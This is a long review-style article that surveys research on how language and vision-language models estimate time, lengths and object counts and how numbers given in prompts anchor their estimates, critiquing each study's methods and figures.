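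Two further experiments fit the idea that GPT-5 bases its estimates on human working times. Its median overestimate fell from a factor of 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 at the highest, which Garikaparthi attributes to slower work coming closer to human speed. After feedback on a single task, its average overestimate fell from a factor of 13.2 to 2.3. This drop fits a constant-factor error, because one correction can't fix a wrong slope. However, part of the improvement may have come from using different tasks before and after the feedback.

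Qwen3-8B's estimates of its own response time seem to account for some of the time it spends reasoning. Garikaparthi concludes that the model ignores this time, because its median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 0.78 to 0.59 when it wrote out its reasoning first. But reasoning also made its responses three to five times as long. If the actual time grew in proportion, the estimates must have at least roughly doubled.

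Even a measured slope would not settle the question, because human and machine times needn't rise together. If a person needs 180 times as long for one task as for another and the machine only 30 times as long, a model that reports human times will show a slope of about 1.5. Researchers would therefore need to time people on the same tasks and fit both:

ln(estimate) = a + b · ln(machine time) + c · ln(human time).

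If models substitute human times for their own, c should be near 1 and b near 0. If they compress their own times, b should be between 0 and 1 and c near 0.

### Estimates of how long people take

If models fall back on human working times, it matters how well they know those times. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate from a task's description how many minutes an expert would need. They used these estimates as a baseline for their own method, which infers human times from which AI models succeed at a task.

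Human annotators had sorted the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified into four groups by time, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The two models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely separated the groups of longer problems. On Cybench, a set of problems from computer security competitions, the models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the times.

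The slope was too low on the software problems, while the main error on the security problems was an upward shift. A single compressed scale for time would not explain why the same models made different errors on different tasks. Missing information can explain the narrow range of estimates on the software problems. A short description of a software fault often doesn't show whether the repair will take ten minutes or a day, so the best estimate lies toward the middle. The example times in the prompts may also have pulled the estimates toward them.

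The overestimates on Cybench may arise partly because the recorded time is that of the first team to solve the problem, which is faster than a typical expert's. To test for compression, researchers would need measured times instead of four broad groups, and prompts without examples.

### When time seems to drag

How long an event feels also depends on what happens during it, and psychologists call the resulting errors temporal illusions. For example, an unexpected picture in a series of similar ones seems to stay on screen longer. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) turned five such illusions into pairs of short stories about events that lasted equally long. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either polishing silver and ironing tablecloths or watching a ceiling fan. Participants said which event felt longer, either to the character or to themselves as readers.

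The researchers tested 60 people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in ten conditions that combined five illusions with two points of view. People showed the expected preference in seven conditions. The models leaned the same way in all seven, but chose the predicted story more often than people did, by an average of 17 percentage points across the conditions (95% interval 12 to 21). For stories like Emily's, people answered that the empty evening felt longer to the character 70% of the time, and models did so 84% of the time.

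Surface wording explains only part of this. When the researchers removed words that named or hinted at the effect, three of the illusions hardly changed. The preference for unfamiliar tasks over familiar ones weakened, and the preference for Emily's empty evening moved close to chance. Some models' choices also depended heavily on the order of the stories. Gemma 3 27B chose the predicted story 96% of the time when it came first and 46% when it came second, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

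A model's stronger preference doesn't mean that it distorts time more than people do. If 70% of people find the empty evening longer, a model that always gives the majority's answer will choose it every time. People also answered quickly and on instinct, which adds noise and pulls their results toward 50%. When the researchers offered "same" as an answer, OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models chose it in up to 85% of cases in some conditions.

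Qwen3-32B mentioned psychological research or a named theory in its written reasoning in 39% of cases, but it chose the predicted story about equally often whether or not it did so. A model can do well on this task by knowing what people find tedious or absorbing, which it can learn from text. The model doesn't have to estimate a duration, so the task can't show whether it would overestimate short intervals or underestimate long ones.

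## Estimating lengths, distances and counts

Lengths, distances and counts have true values, unlike the stories about slow evenings, so researchers can check estimates of them for bias. In recent experiments, some models gave estimates that were too close to the middle of the range, as people do, and most models undercounted large groups of objects, but both errors can occur without a compressed scale.

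### Four tasks with true answers

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models on a benchmark called BayesBench. In its four tasks, a model estimates:

- the position of a marker on a line, as a number from 0 to 1
- the ratio of the shorter of two lines to the longer
- the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path, called a maze
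- the duration of a conversation, from an extract of its transcript

The first three tasks come as text, an image, or both. In the text versions, typed characters stand for the lines, and a written description gives the path.

Each task has three sessions whose true values cover different but overlapping ranges. The prompt for each trial includes earlier trials from the session with the model's own answers, so the model can learn what range to expect. The researchers switched off reasoning modes to get quick estimates, except in GPT-5 Mini, which they could only set to its lowest level of reasoning.

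### Two observers and one straight line

To find out how a model arrives at its estimates, Ma and colleagues fitted several formulas to its answers. The simplest is a linear observer, which answers a true value x with

estimate = s · x + c,

where s is the slope and c a constant. A Bayesian observer instead makes the compromise behind human regression toward the middle:

estimate = (1 − w) · x + w · m,

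where m is the middle of the expected range and w is now the weight of that expectation, called the prior, and not of the impression. The noisier the impression, the larger w should be.

With m = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the Bayesian estimate is 0.8x + 0.1. A linear observer with a slope of 0.8 and a constant of 0.1 gives the same answers, so regression toward the middle is not evidence for one over the other. A model that avoids extreme answers would also produce this line. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that regression alone is not enough to show Bayesian behaviour.

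The overlapping ranges help a little in distinguishing a Bayesian observer from a model that always shrinks its answers toward 0.5. Suppose one session runs from 0.1 to 0.5, another runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and w is 0.3. For a true value of 0.45, a Bayesian observer that has learned both ranges answers 0.405 in the lower session and 0.495 in the higher one. The model that always shrinks toward 0.5 answers 0.465 in both. But a model's answers could also depend on the range for a cruder reason, such as staying close to its last answer.

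A third formula, the sequential observer, includes this dependence on the last answer. It updates its estimate on every trial:

new estimate = old estimate + K · (x − old estimate),

where K is larger when the old estimate is less certain and the new measurement more precise. With K = 0.8, a true 0.6 yields 0.52 after an estimate of 0.2, but 0.66 after an estimate of 0.9. Over many trials in random order, these answers average out to the same straight line as before.

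Ma and colleagues report that more accurate models generally showed stronger evidence of Bayesian behaviour, especially with images. As the formulas are written, most of that evidence has to come from the sequential observer, because the simpler Bayesian observer can't fit better than a line. This is evidence that earlier trials influence the answers, but it doesn't establish that the model tracks its own uncertainty.

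### Curves that look logarithmic

BayesBench also fits a logarithmic version of each observer, which compresses the true value before estimating it. It reports how strongly the answers favoured Bayesian observers over linear ones, but not how often the logarithmic versions fitted better than the plain ones, so it doesn't settle whether language models compress these quantities.

The comparison would be difficult over a short range anyway. If the true values run from 0.3 to 0.9 and the observer gives the prior a weight of 0.2, the logarithmic version predicts a curve that differs from a straight line by only about 0.01.

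Even a clearly curved pattern need not come from a logarithmic scale. In *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding*, 78 adults placed groups of dots on a number line over nine trials. Their first placements were heavily compressed, but later ones were closer to a straight line. A logarithmic scale and a Bayesian account of regression toward the middle both described the placements well.

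Regression produces a curve when large numbers are harder to judge than small ones. If the numbers centre on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise in each impression is a quarter of the number, as in scalar variability, the best weight for the prior is about 1% for 10 dots but 45% for 90. The estimates are then 10.4 for 10, 50 for 50 and 72 for 90. Large numbers look compressed even though the observer uses a linear scale.

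### Whether models rely more on the prior when they should

A better test of Bayesian behaviour is to change the conditions and see whether w changes in the right direction. An observer should rely more on its expectations when the image is blurred or when it has seen more earlier trials. Ma and colleagues made five such changes in each of the three tasks that have images:

- blurring all images equally
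- blurring them more and more over the session
- lengthening the history in the prompt to 20 trials
- telling the model that the data are noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer
- telling it the range of earlier observations

A model gains a point each time w rises or stays the same, and loses a point each time w falls. It scores nothing if w goes above 0.9, because its answers then barely depend on the input. The total, called the Bayesian consistency score, ranges from −15 to 15.

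| Model | Line ratio | Marker position | Maze distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
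| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If w went up or down at random, most totals would fall within about 5 points of zero. Only GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick are far outside that range, but all nine totals are positive, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

The score can still overstate how Bayesian a model is. One of the five changes is an instruction to be Bayesian, so a rise in w there may only show that the model follows instructions. Ma and colleagues break the score down by task but not by type of change, so the table doesn't separate instruction-following from spontaneous adjustment. A model also gains a point if it is so accurate that its w is zero both before and after a change, which could favour the best models. And a model that can't make out a blurred image may give a safe middle answer without weighing anything.

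The score also depends only on the direction of the change, so a model that raises w from 0.10 to 0.11 when the optimum is 0.50 scores as well as one that raises it to 0.50.

### People, and a model that trusts the wrong source

Ma and colleagues also collected answers from people on a website, with normal images, with blurred images and with a longer history. The strongest models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o) were about as accurate as people or more so. The researchers treat these human data only as a reference point. Their illustration of regression toward the middle compares Llama-4 Maverick with human data from earlier studies, so it shows that the two patterns have a similar shape, but not that they are equally strong.

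Their clearest finding about how models handle uncertainty concerns GPT-5 Mini in the maze task. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always giving the middle of the range, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. The text answers were probably so good because the model still reasoned a little. When it gets both text and image, the best linear combination weights each source by 1 divided by its variance. If we treat the two errors as standard deviations, the text variance is 400 times smaller, so the image should get a weight of

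1 / (400 + 1) ≈ 0.25%.

GPT-5 Mini gave the image more weight than that, which made its estimates less accurate. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates from text and image together were more accurate than the best linear combination of its estimates from each alone. This is possible because a model given both can use one to interpret the other.

### Counting objects in pictures

Pictures of objects, unlike numerals, don't give a model the exact number. People can tell immediately and almost without error how many objects there are, up to about four, which psychologists call subitizing. When people see a larger group too briefly to count, their estimates have scalar variability.

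In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 682 pictures, including dot arrays, photographs of 2 to 10 objects and photographs of 8 to 80. They summarised each model by its counting range, the largest number of dots up to which it gives the exact answer at least 80% of the time. The other columns show how often each model was exactly right on a set of pictures that all nine saw.

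| Model | Counting range | Up to 60 dots | Photos, 2–10 objects | Photos, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36% | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48% | 66% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52% | 62% | 11% |
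| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 59% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66% | 74% | 22% |

All nine models were nearly perfect with up to four dots, as people are. With more dots, they differed widely, though some of the ranges are uncertain. Grok 4.20's range could be anywhere from 3 to 20, and it was right more often than several models with longer ranges.

The weaker models' errors partly fit scalar variability. The next table gives the average error on the photographs of 8 to 80 objects, both as a number of objects and as a share of the midpoint of each group.

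| Objects in the photo | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 2.1 (18%) | 2.5 (22%) |
| 16–25 | 3.5 (17%) | 1.1 (5%) |
| 26–40 | 5.5 (17%) | 2.0 (6%) |
| 41–60 | 16.7 (33%) | 4.2 (8%) |
| 61–80 | 18.3 (26%) | 5.5 (8%) |

GPT-5 mini's error grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of objects up to 40, and faster above that. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly right on 70% of the photographs in the first row, so its high figure there comes from a few large misses. These averages combine the spread of a model's answers with any tendency to undercount, so testing scalar variability properly would require many answers for the same number.

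### Undercounting and compression

All nine models mostly undercounted once the number of objects exceeded their counting range. A compressed scale would produce undercounts, but so would skipping objects, and the shortfall would grow differently in each case. A model with a Stevens exponent of 0.9 that is exact at 5 objects would report 40 for 50 objects and 107 for 150, so the share it misses would rise from 21% to 29%. A model that skips one object in ten would report 45 and 135, missing 10% both times. Nobody seems to have fitted such an exponent to the counts of current models. For the two Geminis, which counted dots exactly up to about 150, the exponent would have to be close to 1.

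Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) also report undercounting in *Numerosity VLM*, but their test's design exaggerates it. They gave seven open models 10,800 artificial pictures of 1 to 100 objects and asked them to choose among the 12 quantities in the set, so no answer could exceed 100. The four best models chose correctly 95% of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 18 and 52% for 29 to 100. For pictures with more than 50 objects, all the models' answers were too low on average.

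Only two of the quantities, 74 and 100, are above 50. Since 100 is the highest option, any wrong answer for a picture of 100 objects is too low. For a picture of 74, only one of the 11 wrong options is too high. A model that sometimes guessed at random would therefore show the same undercounting.

The fall in accuracy from 86% to 52% is more informative, because an observer who followed Weber's law would not show it. From 5 upward, each quantity is roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the one before it, so such an observer would find the steps about equally hard. These models probably count small groups exactly and estimate larger ones poorly, which resembles the human pattern, except that the models lose precision more steeply.

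The researchers also varied the pictures to find out which visual cues matter. Keeping the total area of the objects constant, so that each object shrinks as the number grows, raised the three weaker models' accuracy from 20% to 32%. These models may have estimated the number from the size of the objects, which is a reliable clue when the total area is constant. Packing the objects more densely made no significant difference. Replacing textured objects with plain silhouettes lowered the four better models' accuracy from 78% to 72%, but turning the silhouettes into grey dots raised it to 81%. Accuracy varied far more between models than between any of these conditions.

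### Where the count gets lost

A vision-language model turns the image into vectors with a vision encoder, then passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Fu, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the number of objects from each layer. The number was readable in early layers of the encoder, and by the end of the encoder both the better and the weaker models represented it well. But in the weaker models, this information faded in the last layers of the language model.

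Jia and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that likewise found the count in a model's visual features but not in its answer. As with scientific notation, the classifiers were trained for the task and the models weren't, so the classifiers' success doesn't prove that the language model damages a finished count. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) does provide some causal evidence, because changing how strongly the language model attended to the image modestly improved its counting.

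Fu, Li and colleagues also tested whether models that count well have a compressed number line in their language component. They gave each model's language component the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 100 and projected the hidden states onto their direction of greatest spread. In the four better counters, a logarithm explained 95% of the variation in position and a straight line explained 73%. But the number line was also compressed in the worst counter, InternVL3-1B, which counted the objects correctly in only 16% of the pictures. There, a logarithm explained 84% of the variation and a straight line 45%. So a model can space numerals logarithmically and still count objects very poorly.

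### Favoured numbers

Some models miscount because they keep giving the same few answers. The three weaker models in Fu, Li and colleagues' study tended to repeat a small set of numbers whatever the picture showed. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the counts predicted by CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, also cluster on a few frequent values. *CountVideoBench* attributes poor counting partly to training on image captions, which give models almost no practice in telling exact numbers apart.

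Knowledge about an object can also bias a model's count toward the usual number. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on altered images in which an object had an unusual number of some feature, as a five-legged dog would. The models gave the object's usual count 39% of the time and some other wrong count only 11% of the time. Poor counting alone would have scattered the errors more widely.

An informal dot-counting experiment, *How AI Counts Things*, gives a more extreme example. With reasoning off, xAI's Grok answered 25 for every picture with 24 to 31 dots. Gemini and Llama models also tended to repeat certain numbers, though less strongly. No published study seems to confirm the tendency to answer 25, so the exact number may depend on the model and the pictures.

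A model's preference for certain numbers can look like a different bias. Over the range from 24 to 31, Grok's answers form a flat line, which resembles complete regression toward the middle, but a regressing model's answers would settle at the midpoint, 27.5. Over a range from 1 to 100, the same preference would produce small steps around a line that might be almost straight. Researchers therefore need a wide range and many different counts to distinguish rounding from regression. The same applies to models that round percentages.

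### Counting with reasoning, region by region

Asking for just a number doesn't guarantee a quick estimate, because many models reason before they answer. In Jia and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced 480 hidden reasoning tokens per picture, and more than 3,000 for 150 dots. Its range of 150 probably reflects some kind of counting rather than a sense of number at a glance.

Switching reasoning off reduced the counting range from 7 to 4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 7 to 2 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's overall accuracy also fell by 9 percentage points, while Flash-Lite's hardly changed. Reasoning can't be switched off completely in Gemini 3.7 Flash, and at the lowest setting its range only fell from 150 to 120.

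Writing out the count step by step raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on dots from 36% to 58%, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22%. It also shortened Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting range from 150 to 80, and that model's written answers suggest why. In six of its 30 answers for pictures with 80 or more dots, it counted row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated each and added up the estimates. Only eight of these were exact, and on average they fell short by about seven dots. Some of this difference may come from the pictures, because rows are easier to follow when the dots form a regular grid.

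Grok made the same error in the informal experiment. With reasoning on, it divided a picture of 26 dots into five bands, counted 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3, and correctly added them up to 23. When the experimenter gave the dots different colours, which provided ready-made groups, Grok's answers rose to about 26 in all five layouts. The dots had not moved, so Grok missed three because it failed to keep track of them, not because its sense of number was compressed. The post also cites a 2026 study by Solstad and colleagues in which people lost items at the borders between regions.

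Dividing a picture can also make the count too high. Jia and colleagues cut pictures into four overlapping tiles, had models mark the objects in each, and removed marks that nearly coincided. For photographs with an average of 6 objects, the average answer was 9.9, because large objects extended into several tiles and the models counted them more than once.

In a separate test, the models could place numbered tags on the objects and look at the result, much as a child points while counting, which showed which objects they missed. On the photographs of 8 to 80 objects, Flash-Lite skipped 38% of the objects and counted only about 4% twice. Mistakes could also cancel out to give a correct total. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 32 for a photograph of 46 logs. With tags it reached 46, but it had missed two logs, tagged one twice and placed one tag on nothing.

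Tagging made the count traceable but rarely more accurate. GPT-5 mini placed its tags imprecisely, and its accuracy on the dot arrays dropped from 48% to 18%. The models that placed tags more precisely seemed to count them. When the researchers secretly removed a tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the exact count on every trial of the informal experiment, but the experiment used only six counts. Gemini 3.7 Flash's results are better evidence that a model can count dots reliably, because it was right on 97% of 272 arrays that varied in number, size, colour and arrangement. But on photographs of 61 to 80 objects, it gave the exact count only 23% of the time.

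## Anchoring on a number given in the prompt

An irrelevant number can also distort an estimate. People who have just seen a high number tend to give higher estimates than people who have just seen a low one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Language models show it too, but mostly on questions they can't otherwise answer correctly. On questions they can, some recent models' answers hardly change.

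### The wheel and the anchoring index

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, had people watch a wheel of fortune that always stopped at 10 or 65. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

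Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a measure that allows comparison between questions:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The average in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment was 0.49.

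The index depends on where the experimenter puts the anchors. If anchors of 5 and 95 had produced the same 20-point shift, the index would have been only 0.22. Jacowitz and Kahneman therefore set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a separate group that had seen no anchor. Most experiments on language models choose anchors differently, so their indices are only roughly comparable with the human ones.

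### Two-step questions and stray numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). They wrote the questions with the help of the model DeepSeek-R1. For 60 of them, the model followed the two-step procedure. For example, it said whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimated the number. For the other 40, the model read a sentence with an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", before a question such as how much a pelican weighs.

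The researchers usually collected 100 answers per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the answers under the two anchors differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Average index, two-step | Anchored, two-step | Anchored, stray number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
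| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues put the human index at 0.4 to 0.6, so in the two-step results the models seem to anchor about as much as humans or slightly less. They deliberately chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to know, which probably makes anchoring look more common than it is on ordinary questions.

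The last column is harder to interpret. For stray numbers, the researchers measured the average relative difference between a model's answers with and without the number, ignoring the direction of the difference. If a model's answers vary by 20% anyway, two answers to the same question differ by about 23% on average, which exceeds the 20% that the researchers required. They reduced this problem by discarding extreme answers, and they required a significant average change. But that change could be away from the anchor, and they didn't compare the results with those for a sentence that contained no number. The small models may score badly here partly because their answers are erratic.

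### Partial shifts or all-or-nothing

An average index of 0.4 could mean that a model moves part of the way toward the anchor on every question, or that it copies the anchor on 40% of them and ignores it on the rest. In ten of Huang and colleagues' 11 models, the average index is within 0.04 of the share of anchored questions. Copying the anchor on some questions and ignoring it on others would produce this match. Other mixtures could too, so we would need the index for each question to be sure.

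*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a split of this kind in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The model's median index was 0.000 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Telling the model which psychological effect was being tested did not reduce the index. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would give an average near the human 0.49, even though people usually reach that average because their estimates move part of the way toward the anchor on questions they know something about.

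Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used probabilities instead of sampled answers. He gave six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, five questions like Tversky and Kahneman's, such as one about Asian countries in the United Nations. He left the original question out of the totals because the models might have seen it in training. For each question, he computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and averaged the answers, weighted by probability.

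With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift in estimates across the models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment. Dividing each shift by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an index of 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for people. With other pairs of anchors, the higher anchor also mostly raised the estimates, though Llama-2-7B's estimates sometimes moved the opposite way.

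Copying could explain this result too. If a model put 13% of its probability on repeating the anchor and changed nothing else, its average would shift by 0.13 × 55 = 7.15 points, but its median might hardly move. The human figure is a difference between medians, so the models' smaller shift doesn't show that they are less prone to anchoring than people. These six models are also far weaker than current ones.

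### Confidence matters more than accuracy

Knowledge may partly explain the split in gpt-oss-120B, but a model's confidence also affects whether it resists an anchor. According to the summary in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models that are confidently wrong can resist an anchor, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

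A low anchoring index is weak evidence that a model's estimates are accurate. A wrong estimate can be as firm as a right one, so it might not shift under any anchor. The compromise that explains regression toward the middle would predict this.

It also means that a model's resistance to anchoring on familiar facts doesn't reliably predict how it will handle uncertain quantities, which people most need estimates for.

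### Where the anchor acts inside a model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model the anchor affects the estimate. In this method, researchers run a model normally, run it again with some of its internal values corrupted, and then restore the original values one place at a time to see which ones bring back the original answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, on ten anchored questions, restoring values brought back the original answer only at the positions of the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", in layers before the middle of the network. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no influence on its estimate.

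The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, but their result shows when information about the anchor leaves the anchor's position more clearly than it shows where that information changes the estimate. A transformer has to move information from the words of a question to the position where it writes the answer. After that, restoring the values at the original words makes no difference, whatever the later layers do with the information.

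Owusu and colleagues traced the connections between components instead. They turned 100 questions from earlier human experiments into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. The anchor appeared in a sentence about a slot machine. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number, so any difference between the versions had to come from the number.

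They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In all four models, low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it. Because the options roughly span the distance between the anchors, we can add the sizes of the two shifts to get an approximate anchoring index. It is 0.25 for the base Qwen model and 0.34 for the tuned one, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for the two Llama models.

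To trace the effect, the researchers used the difference between two scores that the model computes just before it answers:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option.

Anchors lowered m in every model. The researchers ranked the connections by their estimated contribution to this drop. They kept the top-ranked connections at their control-run values, replaced everything else with values from the anchored run, and measured how much of m this restored.

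Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and connections identified with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. Each model therefore seems to process anchors in both directions through largely the same connections. The most important connections lay in the middle and later layers of Qwen but earlier in Llama, so the early layers that Huang and colleagues found in a Llama model may not be typical.

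Instruction tuning changed which connections carry the anchoring effect more than switching between low and high anchors did. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of its effect, but the top 5% from the tuned version recovered only 29%. A fix that targets particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

These connections may do little more than make the model more likely to pick a number that has already appeared. The anchor is one of the options, and m compares that option with the correct one, so this tendency would lower m even if the model's estimate of the quantity had not changed. One way to check is to remove the anchor from the options and see whether the numbers near it become more likely. The number of options clearly matters, because the tuned Qwen model shifted away from both anchors when it was given only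 two options.

### Remedies that help only sometimes

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two models. The table shows the share of two-step and stray-number questions, combined, that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supply background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
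| Let the model revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Have the model set a standard, then reason | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Only the last one made a large difference, and only in Llama. In Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the two-step questions from 43% to 35% but raised it for stray numbers from 35% to 50%.

The evidence that reasoning modes reduce anchoring is more encouraging but indirect. The two reasoning models had the lowest indices in Huang and colleagues' test, but they were also large and strong, and GPT-4o did nearly as well without a reasoning mode. Testing one model with the mode on and off would separate the effect of reasoning from that of size and strength. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations.

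By contrast, Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor reliably reduced anchoring in GPT models. Their prompt may be partly responsible. They told the model that the hints might or might not be relevant, but also asked for an educated guess "based on the provided information", so a model that used the hint was following instructions.

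Another idea is to average several guesses, which is often better than a single guess in research on people. Jhang (2026) tested this on models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asking for five estimates with weights that add up to 1 and taking the weighted average. When the prompt described the anchor as random, this lowered the anchoring index of Qwen3-8B from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20.

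A model that has learned the answer must still produce alternatives when asked for five estimates, and the anchor is an easily available one. Jhang set his anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. If the true value were 100 and the model gave the anchor a fifth of the weight, its estimates would average 110 with the high anchor and 93 with the low one. That gives about 0.20 on Jhang's version of the index, the same as the result for gpt-oss-120b. He did not test this explanation.

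People's repeated guesses help most when their errors are at least partly independent, but a model writes its five estimates in one response, where each is influenced by those before it. In a further experiment, Jhang gave four models probability problems with exact answers. The average error was 0.76 percentage points when the models worked through the arithmetic first, 5.05 when they answered directly, 7.75 when they listed several estimates, and 10.51 when they also gave weights. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points, so asking for weights had made the estimates themselves worse.

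### When following the anchor is reasonable

For an invented quantity, the anchor may be the only information a model has, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* acknowledges that repeating it is arguably rational in that case. An anchor can also be informative about a real quantity. People rarely ask whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords unless 2,500 is a sensible guess, and a model trained on human conversation could have learned this.

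In many practical cases, the number in the prompt is also evidence about the answer. An opening offer in a negotiation, for example, is evidence of what the other side will accept. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that information about an earlier score lowered seven of eight models' ratings of a piece of work by up to 0.71 points. But an earlier score is evidence of quality, and the prompts also presented the task as a revision, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the number. The same problem arises when a model is shown the crowd's forecast, which is evidence about the outcome.

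Tversky and Kahneman dealt with this by letting people see the wheel spin. A model can only read that a wheel was spun, and numbers in that kind of text are usually relevant. Jhang's design suits models better because it presents the same number either as the output of a random generator or as coming from a reliable source. Anyone who weighs evidence properly should ignore the random number and give the reliable one some weight, so Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 for random numbers is hard to justify as a proper use of evidence.

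However, Jhang's random anchors contained some information, because he derived them from the correct answers. A model that repeated them would never be off by more than a factor of about 1.5, which may be closer than its own guess. Anchoring could therefore make a model more accurate in this test, though this doesn't justify Qwen3-8B's anchoring, since it had no information about how the anchors were chosen.

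GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both recent commercial models, had small indices for random anchors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions correctly that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for those two models. Invented quantities have the opposite problem because they have no correct answer. Questions that current models can answer only roughly, such as to within a factor of two, are more informative. Researchers could find such questions by asking each model several times without an anchor and measuring the spread of its answers.

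Repeating one question many times does not replace asking a range of questions. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* describes a single pricing scenario, run 20 times per model in each condition. The index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave identical answers every time, so their 20 runs carry no more information than one.

### Anchoring without a compressed scale

Compression alone predicts that other numbers in the prompt won't change a model's estimate. Anchoring can happen on any scale, compressed or not, so the two are connected only if the estimate moves toward the anchor by ratio.

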